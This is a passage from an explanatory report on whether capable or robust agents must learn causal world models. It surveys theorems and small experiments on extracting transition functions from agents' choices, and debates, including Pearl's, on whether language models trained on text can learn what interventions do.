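The method works back through the graph one step at a time to reach more distant causes. Suppose Z affects X, and setting Z to 1 makes X equal 1 with probability 0.8. Then Y equals 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so in a mixture of "set Z to 1" and "set Y to 0", the guess flips when the probability of "set Z to 1" is 0.5/0.74, or about 0.68. The experimenter already knows how Y responds to X, so the 0.8 is the only unknown left. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the same intuition as an induction in which the agent must know how the payoff's direct causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on.

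The causal model must also include variables that matter only because the agent observes them. For example, a barometer doesn't affect the rain, but a person who uses one to decide whether to take an umbrella has to know how the needle responds to pressure in order to cope with any change in the air pressure or the instrument.

Richens and Everitt find it surprising that one agent's decisions can reveal so much. Neither the experimenter nor the agent has to observe X, Y or Z. But the experimenter must know which variables exist and what the payoffs are, and must be able to ask about interventions on each variable.

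### Agents that make mistakes

An agent that is allowed some regret may change its guess a little early or late. In the guessing game, the expected payoffs of the two guesses differ by 1.8p − 1, so an agent allowed a regret of δ can choose either guess when this difference is between −δ and δ. The true probability is 90%, and the experimenter's estimate can be off by the following amounts.

| Permitted regret | Flip can occur between | Estimate can lie between |
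|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.550 and 0.561 | 89% and 91% |
| 0.05 | 0.528 and 0.583 | 86% and 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.500 and 0.611 | 82% and 100% |

If the permitted regret is 0.5, an agent that tosses a coin qualifies, and its guesses reveal nothing.

The errors can be much larger for variables further back in the causal chain. Suppose Y equals 1 with probability 60% after X is set to 1 and 40% after X is set to 0. Any error in the estimate for Y then becomes five times as large in the estimate of how X responds to its own causes. After three such weak links, the error is 125 times as large, so even a regret of 0.01 may leave the probability at the far end of the chain almost completely undetermined. The error is still proportional to δ, as Theorem 2 states, but the constant can be very large because an agent can be wrong about things that hardly affect its payoff and still have low regret.

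Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden variables, one of which might cause the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. Their motivating example is two diseases that doctors can cure but not detect. Curing one disease in a population changes which patients benefit from pain relief, so a researcher could learn how the diseases are related by watching how doctors change their prescriptions.

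In the simulation, the permitted regret was a fraction of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions in the unchanged environment. When it was 30%, the method found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, whereas picking a direction at random would be correct about half the time. The errors in the graph and the probabilities appeared to grow less than proportionally with the permitted regret.

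So, at least in tiny environments, an agent's decisions can reveal the direction of causation even if the agent is fairly careless. But the researchers didn't train any agents. They calculated the best decision from the true model and had the simulated agent choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The experiment therefore tests the method for extracting a model, not whether trained agents become robust enough for the method to work.

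### How much robustness the result requires

The agent in these theorems receives a description of each change. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result stronger, because knowing what has changed can only make the task easier. An agent that copes without the description could also cope with it by ignoring it, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one.

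That argument works for an agent that has to act well immediately, but it is less convincing for one that can practise in the changed environment. Suppose an agent starts with no causal knowledge and learns the best decision by trial and error after each change. An experimenter could still read the causal model from its final policies, but the information would have come from the practice. Richens and Everitt allow for this when they discuss transfer learning, where a system trained in some environments has to work in others. They say that the original training data and the data from the new environments must together determine the causal model. For agents that adapt without retraining, they draw the stronger conclusion that the agent must already have learned one.

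The theorems also require robustness to infinitely many changes, because every value of p gives a different mixture. Real agents probably handle far fewer. Richens and Everitt expect such agents to still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

The guessing game illustrates what can still be inferred about causal knowledge when an agent handles only some changes. If an agent handles only "set X to 1" and guesses 1, then Y equals 1 at least half the time under that change. If it also handles mixtures with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, and changes its guess between them, the probability that Y equals 1 when X is set to 1 must be between 83% and 100%. Each additional mixture can narrow the range. An agent that copes only with changes to Y reveals nothing about X, because it can choose well without knowing that X exists. In general, an agent needs only enough causal knowledge to rank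 its actions correctly under the changes it handles.

Many current systems are far less robust than the theorems require. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing learned world models, reports that even mild changes to the environment sharply reduced planning success for most of the models tested. Because the theorems don't apply to such systems, they can't be used to determine whether these systems have learned anything causal. A planner might fail because its causal model is wrong or because it doesn't recognise the objects in an altered image. Prediction error wasn't enough to determine this in those tests either, since the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

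Even for an agent that meets the conditions, "has learned a causal model" means only that its policies contain the same information as such a model. A huge table listing the best action for every possible change would qualify, so qualifying doesn't show that an agent uses a causal model when it chooses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also treats an agent as a map from changes to policies, and assumes that all agents make the best possible use of their world models.

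### When actions affect the environment

The original theorems don't cover most planning, because planners usually act to change something. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to decisions that affect the payoff by changing the environment, such as a factory robot's decisions to move around, use tools and transform products.

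*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), an earlier workshop paper, gives the details. In its main example, an agent tries to match a variable A. Its decision affects another variable B, which may affect A. The experimenter sets B to 0 so that the decision can't influence A through B, and the agent only has to guess A. A then equals 0 with probability 0.7. When the experimenter mixes this intervention with "set A to 1", the agent's choice flips where the probability of setting B to 0 is 5/7 (0.5/0.7, as in the earlier calculation). With B set to 1, the probability that A equals 0 is only 0.1, so B must affect A.

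The workshop paper assumes that the agent's choices are optimal, and leaves agents with some regret to later work. It also assumes that the experimenter already knows which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate this kind of decision with an agent that controls a sprinkler to keep grass wet. Rain also affects whether the grass is wet, and the month affects the chance of rain. Under their assumptions, the experimenter would have to know in advance how the sprinkler affects the grass, which is what a planner most needs to know.

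Another assumption is that no action is best for every value of the variables on which the payoff directly depends. The sprinkler example seems to violate this assumption. Its payoff depends on whether the grass is wet and whether the sprinkler is on, and for grass in a given state, wet or dry, leaving the sprinkler off always gives a higher payoff because running it has a cost. The same problem arises whenever the payoff is the value of an outcome minus the cost of the action, which is a common way to set up a planning problem.

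The method recovers more when actions take effect one step later. Ceriscioli and Mohan apply it to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard model of planning where an agent acts repeatedly and sees only part of the state. They take two consecutive steps, treat the earlier action as an ordinary variable, and use the agent's later choice to recover how everything in the earlier step, including the action, affects the later one. This gives them the transition function. The experimenter still has to know any effects an action has within the same step.

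Two steps may not be representative if the environment changes over time. On a farm in the rainy season, irrigation makes almost no difference because the soil is already saturated. A model recovered from two rainy days would wrongly imply that irrigation never affects soil moisture. The work needed to recover a model is also a practical obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

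### When nobody announces the change

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to discover the change for themselves. Each episode takes place in one of several domains, which are versions of the environment that can have different transition functions. The agent doesn't know which domain it is in. It condenses what it has seen and done into a memory, then chooses an action based on that memory and its goal.

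Suppose that a good policy has to pass through the same state in two domains, and that the actions that work there in one domain are all bad in the other. An agent that does well in both domains can't have the same memory in both when it reaches that state, because the same memory and goal would lead to the same choice. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two distributions of memories must differ by at least

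1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

The difference between the memories ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Each domain has its own η, in which ε is the agent's regret, ρ is the probability of reaching the state, γᵗ is the discount on rewards t steps away, and g is the reward lost by choosing wrongly there. If, in both domains, the agent always reaches the state, the discount γᵗ is 0.9, a wrong choice loses 0.5 in reward and the regret is 0.045, then each η is 0.1 and the memories must differ by at least 0.8.

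A memory that differs between domains can contain much less information than a causal model. If the only possible change is that the controls are reversed, one bit is enough to tell the domains apart. To get a model of what actions do, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the values of many small test goals can be predicted from the memory. One such goal could give a reward of 1 if the next step leads to a particular square and 0 otherwise. The value of taking an action for that goal equals P(next state is that square | do(action)). A memory from which all these values can be predicted therefore already contains the transition function for the agent's current situation, so most of the result comes from this assumption.

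They tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with one goal up and the other down. In half the episodes, the up and down controls are swapped. The table gives the average success rate over eight training runs. They also trained a separate network to predict what an action at the fork will do, and the last two columns give the prediction error with and without the agent's internal state as input.

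| Agent | Success | Error with internal state | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees its last three steps | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent memory of states | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but told the domain | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent memory and told the domain | 78% | 0% | 52% |

When the agents first reached the fork, their internal states contained no information about the domain. After they had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the domain with 97% to 100% accuracy from the internal states of the agents with memory. The classifier did no better than chance for the agent without memory. The agents with memory had learned the effect of their controls by intervening, and they could not have learned it by observing the corridor.

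The success rates are harder to interpret. The agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always picking the same direction, so its 19% success rate also reflects unstable training. The recurrent agent that was told the domain still succeeded only 78% of the time, so missing information probably isn't the main reason the other recurrent agents fell short.

ForkWorld shows that agents can learn to try something, remember the result and correct themselves. Strictly speaking, it doesn't test the theorem about memory. That theorem concerns agents with so little regret that they must already choose correctly when good policies reach the fork. No agent can meet that condition in ForkWorld, because it can't know the domain on first arrival.

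### Planning for changes with a causal model

An agent that does have a causal model can use it to work out what has changed and plan accordingly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a delivery rover trained in a city with mild weather and then sent somewhere with different friction or visibility. An ordinary planner may notice that its plans are failing but can't identify which mechanism has changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan model each possible change as an intervention on part of the causal model. The agent keeps a joint probability for every combination of state and change, and updates these probabilities after each action and observation.

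Suppose the rover starts with a 50% probability that the ground is icy. It slips on half of its moves on ice and a tenth of its moves on firm ground. By Bayes' rule, a slip on the first move raises the probability of ice to 83%, while a move without a slip lowers it to 36%.

Now the rover has to choose between a short route, worth 10 on firm ground and nothing on ice, and a long route, worth 6 on either. If b is the probability of ice, the short route is worth 10(1 − b) on average, so it is better when b is below 0.4. The rover should therefore take the long route if it slips and the short one if it doesn't.

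On a graph of expected value against b, each route is a straight line, and the value of choosing the better route is the higher of the two lines. The bend at 0.4, where the lines cross, is the same kind of flip point that the experimenter uses to extract a causal model from an agent. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that for any fixed number of steps, the graph of the best achievable value is still made of straight pieces that only bend upwards, even when the agent is uncertain about both the state and the change. Standard POMDP planning methods depend on this shape, and some other ways of representing an uncertain environment do not preserve it.

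The result is theoretical, and the rover still needs a correct causal model and a list of possible changes with initial probabilities. A short list makes the change easier to identify but may leave out the true one. If the rover's list contains only ice but a worn wheel is making it slip, it will assign an increasingly high probability to ice and keep taking the long route even after it reaches firm ground.

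## How much causal knowledge does the pursuit of many goals require?

A delivery rover that never leaves its home city may still have to run many different errands there, so its goals change while the ground and its wheels stay the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned to handle such varied goals. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can calculate the environment's transition function from the agent's policy alone.

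### Goals with many steps

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a given state or take a given action now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these can be combined in a fixed order to form a longer goal, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions, each of which must work, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer.

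The agent's policy takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate, δ, is a relative form of regret. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best policy's chance. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

### From a choice to a probability

The proof relies on either-or goals in which the agent's first action reveals which alternative it has chosen. Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup in 70% of attempts. Its goal is either to beep and then succeed in at most six of ten attempts, or to flash a lamp and then succeed in more than six. The goal requires the same grasp every time, so the robot can't fail on purpose. It can take as long as it likes to put the cup back between attempts, so only the 70% success rate affects its chances.

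An experimenter poses this goal repeatedly with different cut-offs and notes the robot's first action.

| Cut-off | Chance of at most this many successes | Chance of more | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Beep |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

A robot that always picks the likelier alternative switches from flashing to beeping at seven. The experimenter can infer from this that the grasp's probability of success is between about 65% and 74%. More attempts give a narrower range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

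A less competent robot's choices are harder to interpret. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may pick the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The robot could then switch at six, seven or eight.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

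Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the outcome. Fifty attempts therefore have a depth of 101, including one sub-goal for the opening signal. For P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.22 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. At a depth of 1,001, the limit for the second agent falls to about 0.07, because the tenfold increase in depth offsets a relative success that is a tenth of the perfect agent's.

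The paper also states that for small δ and large n the error shrinks like δ/√n plus 1/n, which for a perfect agent is faster than the formula's 1/√n. The appendix derives the formula from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every δ and n but gives a loose bound. It derives the faster rate by approximating the number of successes with a normal distribution and using an estimate shifted by half a step. For a perfect agent and P = 0.5, the appendix's constants give an error of about 0.06 at a depth of 101 and 0.006 at 1,001, whereas the formula gives 0.07 and 0.02. The approximation doesn't apply at a failure rate of 0.9, so only the formula supports the figures for that case.

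A model with small absolute errors can still miss rare events. With fifty attempts, a perfect agent makes the same choices on these goals whether a transition has a probability of 1% or can't happen, because either way the most likely number of occurrences is zero. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth or some failures need not learn every rare transition. This could be a serious gap if the 1% is the chance that the cup breaks.

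### Agents that only care about the next step

A myopic agent, whose goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, need not know any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy can't be used to bound any single one of them. If one grasp works 90% of the time and another 80%, the agent picks the first, as it would if the figures were 20% and 10%.

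For each outcome, the agent needs to know which action is at least as likely as any other to bring it about. This is also knowledge about interventions, but it doesn't include numerical probabilities. The agent needs those when it makes repeated attempts, because it then has to judge how often the same action will work rather than compare it with another action.

### Reading a model back out

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in a given state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of eleven training lengths, using records of random actions, and then recovered a transition function from each agent's choices. This is the average error in the recovered probabilities for goals of different nominal depths:

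| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own estimates. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps allow about 100 tries of each, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 tries is typically off by about three percentage points.

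All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition for any useful failure rate. The method still recovered accurate models when agents did well on average. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour alone, not that agents built without one would acquire it.

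### Agents that are good at some things

Real agents are likely to be uneven too. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 1 as goals get deeper. The proof covers deterministic agents that consider only the goal and the current state. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that does 99% as well as the best policy on each sub-goal has 37% of the best policy's chance of completing 100 sub-goals, and less than 10% of its chance of completing 230. The error formula remains correct but is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at one depth may do far worse at ten times that depth.

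Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time by asking the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 occurrences in a series of attempts. For the cup, six and seven successes in ten are equally likely when the grasp works 7/11 of the time, so the agent's choice shows whether the probability is above or below about 64%. If the agent's failure rate on such goals is low, the error is at most the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/n and a term that depends on δ. The second term doesn't shrink with depth, and is about 0.03 for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

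A maze with 625 states had a key and a door at transitions that had passed this test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model.

The examiner needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes, so the test can be used to check an agent against a simulator but not to discover an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, the same behaviour would count as competent under some false model of the environment. Someone who assumes that the agent is competent could therefore recover the wrong model.

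### What the agent's own actions bring about

In this report's terms, the recovered model, which Richens and colleagues call "predictive", consists of interventional predictions about the agent's own actions. It is a transition function, so it gives the probability of the next state when the agent takes an action, regardless of which policy produced the action.

The hospital example from the start of the report shows why observational predictions wouldn't be enough. Suppose an agent can't see severity and takes patients as they come. The doctors' records show that 54% of treated patients recover, but 70% would recover if everyone received the treatment. The agent has to treat the next ten patients and choose, with its first action, between "at most five recover" and "more than five recover". If it relies on the 54% figure, it will estimate a 52% chance that at most five recover, and choose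 that option. The true chance of that outcome is 15%, compared with 85% for the alternative, so the agent's failure rate on this goal is 82%.

An agent with a low failure rate on all such goals must act on something close to the 70%, however it was trained. Training on records won't necessarily provide the right number. If an agent learned only from the doctors' records, either it lacks this competence or something else supplied the missing causal knowledge.

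Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the transition function encodes "a degree of causal information" and leave the question of how much to later work. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, more explicitly calls the same object the "interventional transition kernel". His theorems show that, in environments where the agent sees the whole state, an agent with low average regret must have learned this kernel approximately. Because regret is averaged, a few complete failures no longer disqualify an agent.

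### What the agent can leave out

A transition function doesn't have to include the causal relations between variables that change at the same time. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within a single time step. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of new values, and almost all such functions are equally consistent with Y causing X.

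Suppose a robot can either wait or press a button that affects the two lights, X and Y. After a press, both lights are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each is on alone 5% of the time. The button might control X, which then controls Y, or it might control Y, which then controls X. The four probabilities are the same in either case, so the robot can work out the best policy for any goal involving the lights without knowing which case is true.

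Now a technician fixes X in the "on" position. After the next press, Y will be on 90% of the time if X controls Y, and 50% of the time if Y controls X. A robot that has to adapt to this change without practice needs to know which controls which, as we would expect from Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed environments. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. They suggest that agents' abilities may form a ladder that matches Pearl's ladder of causation, with each ability requiring a certain amount of causal knowledge.

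The example of the lights establishes one half of this conclusion, that pursuing new goals doesn't require knowing the causal arrow. The other half relies on a theorem whose original version covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so the two results apply to slightly different kinds of agents.

What the robot can leave out also depends on what it can do. If it had a second button that switched on X and directly affected nothing else, the transition function would have to include how often Y comes on after that button is pressed. This depends on the direction of the arrow, so the direction would then matter for the robot's own goals. The robot could also observe the direction if Y responded one step after X, since it would see X change before Y. The pursuit of many goals therefore requires an agent to know the effects of the actions available to it, but not the effects of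 actions that only others can take.

### Agents that toss coins or can't see

The original theorem excludes agents that randomise. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives in an either-or goal, its chance of success is the average of their chances, which is at least half of the better one. An agent that knows nothing about the cup can therefore keep its failure rate on these goals to 0.5 or less. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that randomising agents with failure rates below 0.5 still reveal the transition function, though less precisely. For a perfect agent, P = 0.5 and a depth of 101, the bound on the error rises from about 0.07 to 0.11.

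Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. An either-or goal about fifty attempts, written out in full, lists all of the roughly one quadrillion possible orders of successes and failures. He instead uses goals with only two alternatives, such as several successes in a row or several failures in a row. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment. With the cup, three successes in a row have a 34% chance and a single failure has a 30% chance, so the robot should choose the successes. Four successes in a row have only a 24% chance, so it should then choose the failure. These two choices show that the grasp's probability of success is between 68% and 72%.

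In his extension to agents that see only part of the state, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals have no time limit, an agent that acts at random after its first action will eventually try the right action in the right state, without knowing that it has done so. So it needs the transition probability only to choose its first action.

This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred to what the agent observes, and all states looked alike, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. So we can conclude little from this part of the theorem about agents that are judged by what they can see. Nayebi takes a different approach to partial observation, turning predictions into bets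 between two outcomes, and proves that low regret requires a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the hidden state.

### Containing a model and using one

For these agents, as for agents that cope with changed environments, recovering a model from their choices doesn't show that they represent the model or plan with it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

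A lookup table could again be enough. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a table with 100,000 entries could hold the answers to fifty either-or questions about every possible transition. A second, smaller table could list the action to take in each state to reach each other state. A robot with these tables would pass every test in the proof without predicting anything, because the causal knowledge would already have been used to produce the tables. An experimenter could still calculate the transition function from the robot's answers.

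No table of answers could cover all the goals in the theorem, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent that handles any goal it receives must work out its answers somehow, so a table is an implausible account of a general agent. This doesn't establish that the agent works them out by simulating the future.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses its model by altering the internal parts that seem to represent the world and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, since expecting the agent to respond sensibly to such alterations comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. Observing only behaviour can also miss an accurate model, because an agent that plans poorly may fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply.

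### Controllers that need no model

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is an older attempt to show that competence requires a model. By "model" they meant a system whose states correspond to those of the thing it regulates, so that it behaves like a simplified copy. However, a controller that always does the same thing can satisfy the theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, also point out that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex".

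Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that applies to every good regulator but uses a weaker notion of a model. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs will change consistently as the agent senses new things. For example, an observer could interpret a thermostat's "heating on" state as the belief that the room is cool enough to heat safely.

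The beliefs can be trivial. If a heater that is always on keeps a greenhouse between 19 °C and 25 °C, its only belief is that the temperature is in that range, and that belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why many simple artificial creatures can do their tasks with no apparent model. They also stress that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent's goal.

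A fixed action may be perfect for a single goal like the heater's, but the robot with the cup has to answer questions with many different cut-offs, and no fixed first action is right for all of them. This is why Richens and colleagues get a stronger result. Their result also concerns the environment's true probabilities, whereas the beliefs in the other theorem belong to an interpretation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without an internal model of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues think their theorem removes one of the main reasons for building agents this way, because an agent general enough to meet its conditions must learn a model. Even if they are right, training an agent without an explicit model could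 still be the most efficient way to give it an implicit one.

Brooks's argument also remains plausible for agents that can keep trying. A robot can get through a sticking door by pushing until it opens, without knowing how often a push works. It needs that probability if it must decide beforehand whether to push or find another door, and has to get the choice right. Richens and colleagues themselves expect that where the world is too complicated to model well, agents will have to learn as they act. There, a planner would have to do something close to what Brooks recommended, and look at the world again after each step.

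## Can a system trained only on text learn what interventions do?

The theorems about capable agents establish that these agents must have learned what their actions do, but not how they learned it. A robot can learn by acting and observing the results. A language model spends most of its training in pretraining, where it predicts the next word in texts that people have written. It takes no actions during pretraining, so anything it learns then about interventions has to come from the texts.

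Pearl argued in 2018 that no such system could get beyond correlations. Some researchers had objected when he compared neural networks to textbook curve-fitting, because deep learning is meant to avoid fitting its data too closely. Pearl answered that, whatever the objective, a system that optimises some property of the data it observes "while making no reference to the world outside the data" stays on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation. He told Quanta Magazine that all the achievements of deep learning amount to "just fitting a curve to data" (*To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, 2018).

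The argument holds for purely observational data, such as the records of the two lights. But it applies to language models only if text is also purely observational.

### Reports of experiments

Suppose an electrician writes in a logbook that she switched light X on ten times and that Y came on nine times. By the earlier calculation, this result is about 40 times as likely if X causes Y as if it doesn't, and the ratio is the same for anyone who reads the logbook. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about language models. Data from an experiment are still interventional when someone reads them in a scientific paper. The internet is full of such papers, and of debugging accounts, recipes and repair manuals, which also record what happens when somebody does something.

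Training is passive if the learner doesn't act, and data are observational if nobody set the actions from outside. A passive learner can therefore receive data full of interventions.

People also state causal claims outright. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives the example of a textbook sentence saying that clamping one variable breaks the spurious correlation between two others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that a description from a trusted teacher can be as useful as a demonstration or direct experience. The description may also be short. By the measure in *The Causal Description Gap*, choosing among three equally likely mechanisms for the lights takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, which the electrician can supply by saying that X controls Y.

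### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes learning from text as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text a system observes can include the necessary causal assumptions.

To make this precise, they consider two structural causal models, one of some part of the world and one of what people write about it. The second is "meta" with respect to the first if its observational distribution answers interventional questions about the first. Their example is the finding that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has high chocolate consumption with probability ½ and, independently, many laureates with probability ½. Other countries have neither. Then

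P(many laureates | high consumption) = ½

P(many laureates | do(high consumption)) = P(many laureates) = ¼

No one can work out the second line from the consumption and laureate figures alone, because chocolate might produce laureates. Someone can work it out if they have also read that wealth explains both and that chocolate has no effect on laureates.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the answer was in its training data and was the best one under its training objective. If so, the model is reciting causal knowledge like a parrot. They suggest that learning from measurements that temperature falls with altitude gives what we would call understanding, while learning it from Wikipedia does not. They also point out that a system that learns from written statements will learn false ones too.

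This difference matters little for planning. A walker who has read that mountains are cold will pack a jacket, as will one who has measured the temperature there. Zečević and colleagues themselves say that a model is causal with respect to a question if it has the right interventional answer, wherever the answer came from. The disagreement is about whether such a model can generalize to new cases. An earlier version of their paper, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, concluded that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess".

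The conjecture remains unproven. Proving it would require tracing the causal facts in the training data and showing that they were the best answers under the training objective, and the researchers consider both steps close to infeasible. They tested only whether models answer correctly. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45% and GPT-4 scored 100%. They suspected that GPT-4 had seen these questions in training, since an earlier version of the paper was online. They raise no such suspicion about six questions on invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, all of which GPT-4 also answered correctly. The training text is unlikely to have included what a Quab causes, so the model probably applied a rule to premises it had just read. Counting the rule itself as a recited fact would make reciting include some of the generalisation that the parrot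 thesis rules out.

### What Pearl changed his mind about

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, the mathematician Dana Mackenzie (2023) interviewed Pearl, his co-author, about ChatGPT. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof because he hadn't allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore", since text may contain information from the upper two rungs.

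The mathematical restrictions still hold, but Pearl had changed his view of which kind of data language models receive. A commenter in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum discussion, interprets Pearl's remark similarly. Pearl also told Mackenzie that a system trained on data from actual firing squads, instead of texts about causes, could not even understand a question about firing squads.

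Pearl tested ChatGPT on a firing squad problem in which two riflemen shoot at the captain's signal and the prisoner dies. He asked what would have happened if the first rifleman had refrained. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the second shot would still have killed the prisoner. Pearl gave the answer an A+ but maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model. He said it would need prompting from scratch if asked about inoculations in a problem with the same structure. In an undated causaLens interview, *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, he conceded that ChatGPT does causal reasoning "in a very sloppy way". Otherwise, he argued, deep learning could answer causal questions only if someone inserted a list of all the questions and answers, whereas a causal model generates the answers from a compact encoding. According to a summary of a 2024 interview, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea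 Pearl*, he also accepted, with reservations, that language models can learn from the causal models in people's writing.

Pearl therefore gave up the claim that training on recorded data rules out correct answers to causal questions. He still claimed that language models don't generalise, but this isn't a theorem, and his evidence in the interview with Mackenzie was his experience with a program from 2023. His point about the list suggests how a network might generalise. If a full list is too long to store, a network that has to predict enough causal statements can lower its error by finding a compact encoding. Wu and Yu conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but still see value in giving agents a separate engine for causal inference.

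### Facts, mechanisms and ways of finding out

Text might give a planner stated facts, such as that aspirin relieves headaches. It might also give general mechanisms, so that a model trained on text about pumps and pipes could predict what closing a valve will do in a building nobody has described. And it might give a strategy for experimenting when the facts are missing, such as the advice in a repair manual to replace one part at a time.

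Even under the parrot thesis, a model can learn the facts stated in its training text. On whether it can also learn mechanisms, the philosopher Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that training on text resembles the experimental method. A scientist changes one circumstance at a time to see whether it affects the result. A language model meets huge numbers of word sequences from different contexts, and to predict well it has to learn which earlier words affect the next one and which don't. After "she never watered the plant, so it", changing "never" to "always" changes what comes next, while replacing "she" with "he" hardly matters.

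But a word can change which word is likely to come next even when the thing it describes has no effect in the world, or has the opposite effect. Suppose the notes from the hospital with the severe and mild cases left out severity. The word "treated" would then make "recovered" less likely, even though the treatment helps. Pietsch says that the structure a model finds in text matches the world if the training texts are adequately chosen, and much of the argument depends on that condition.

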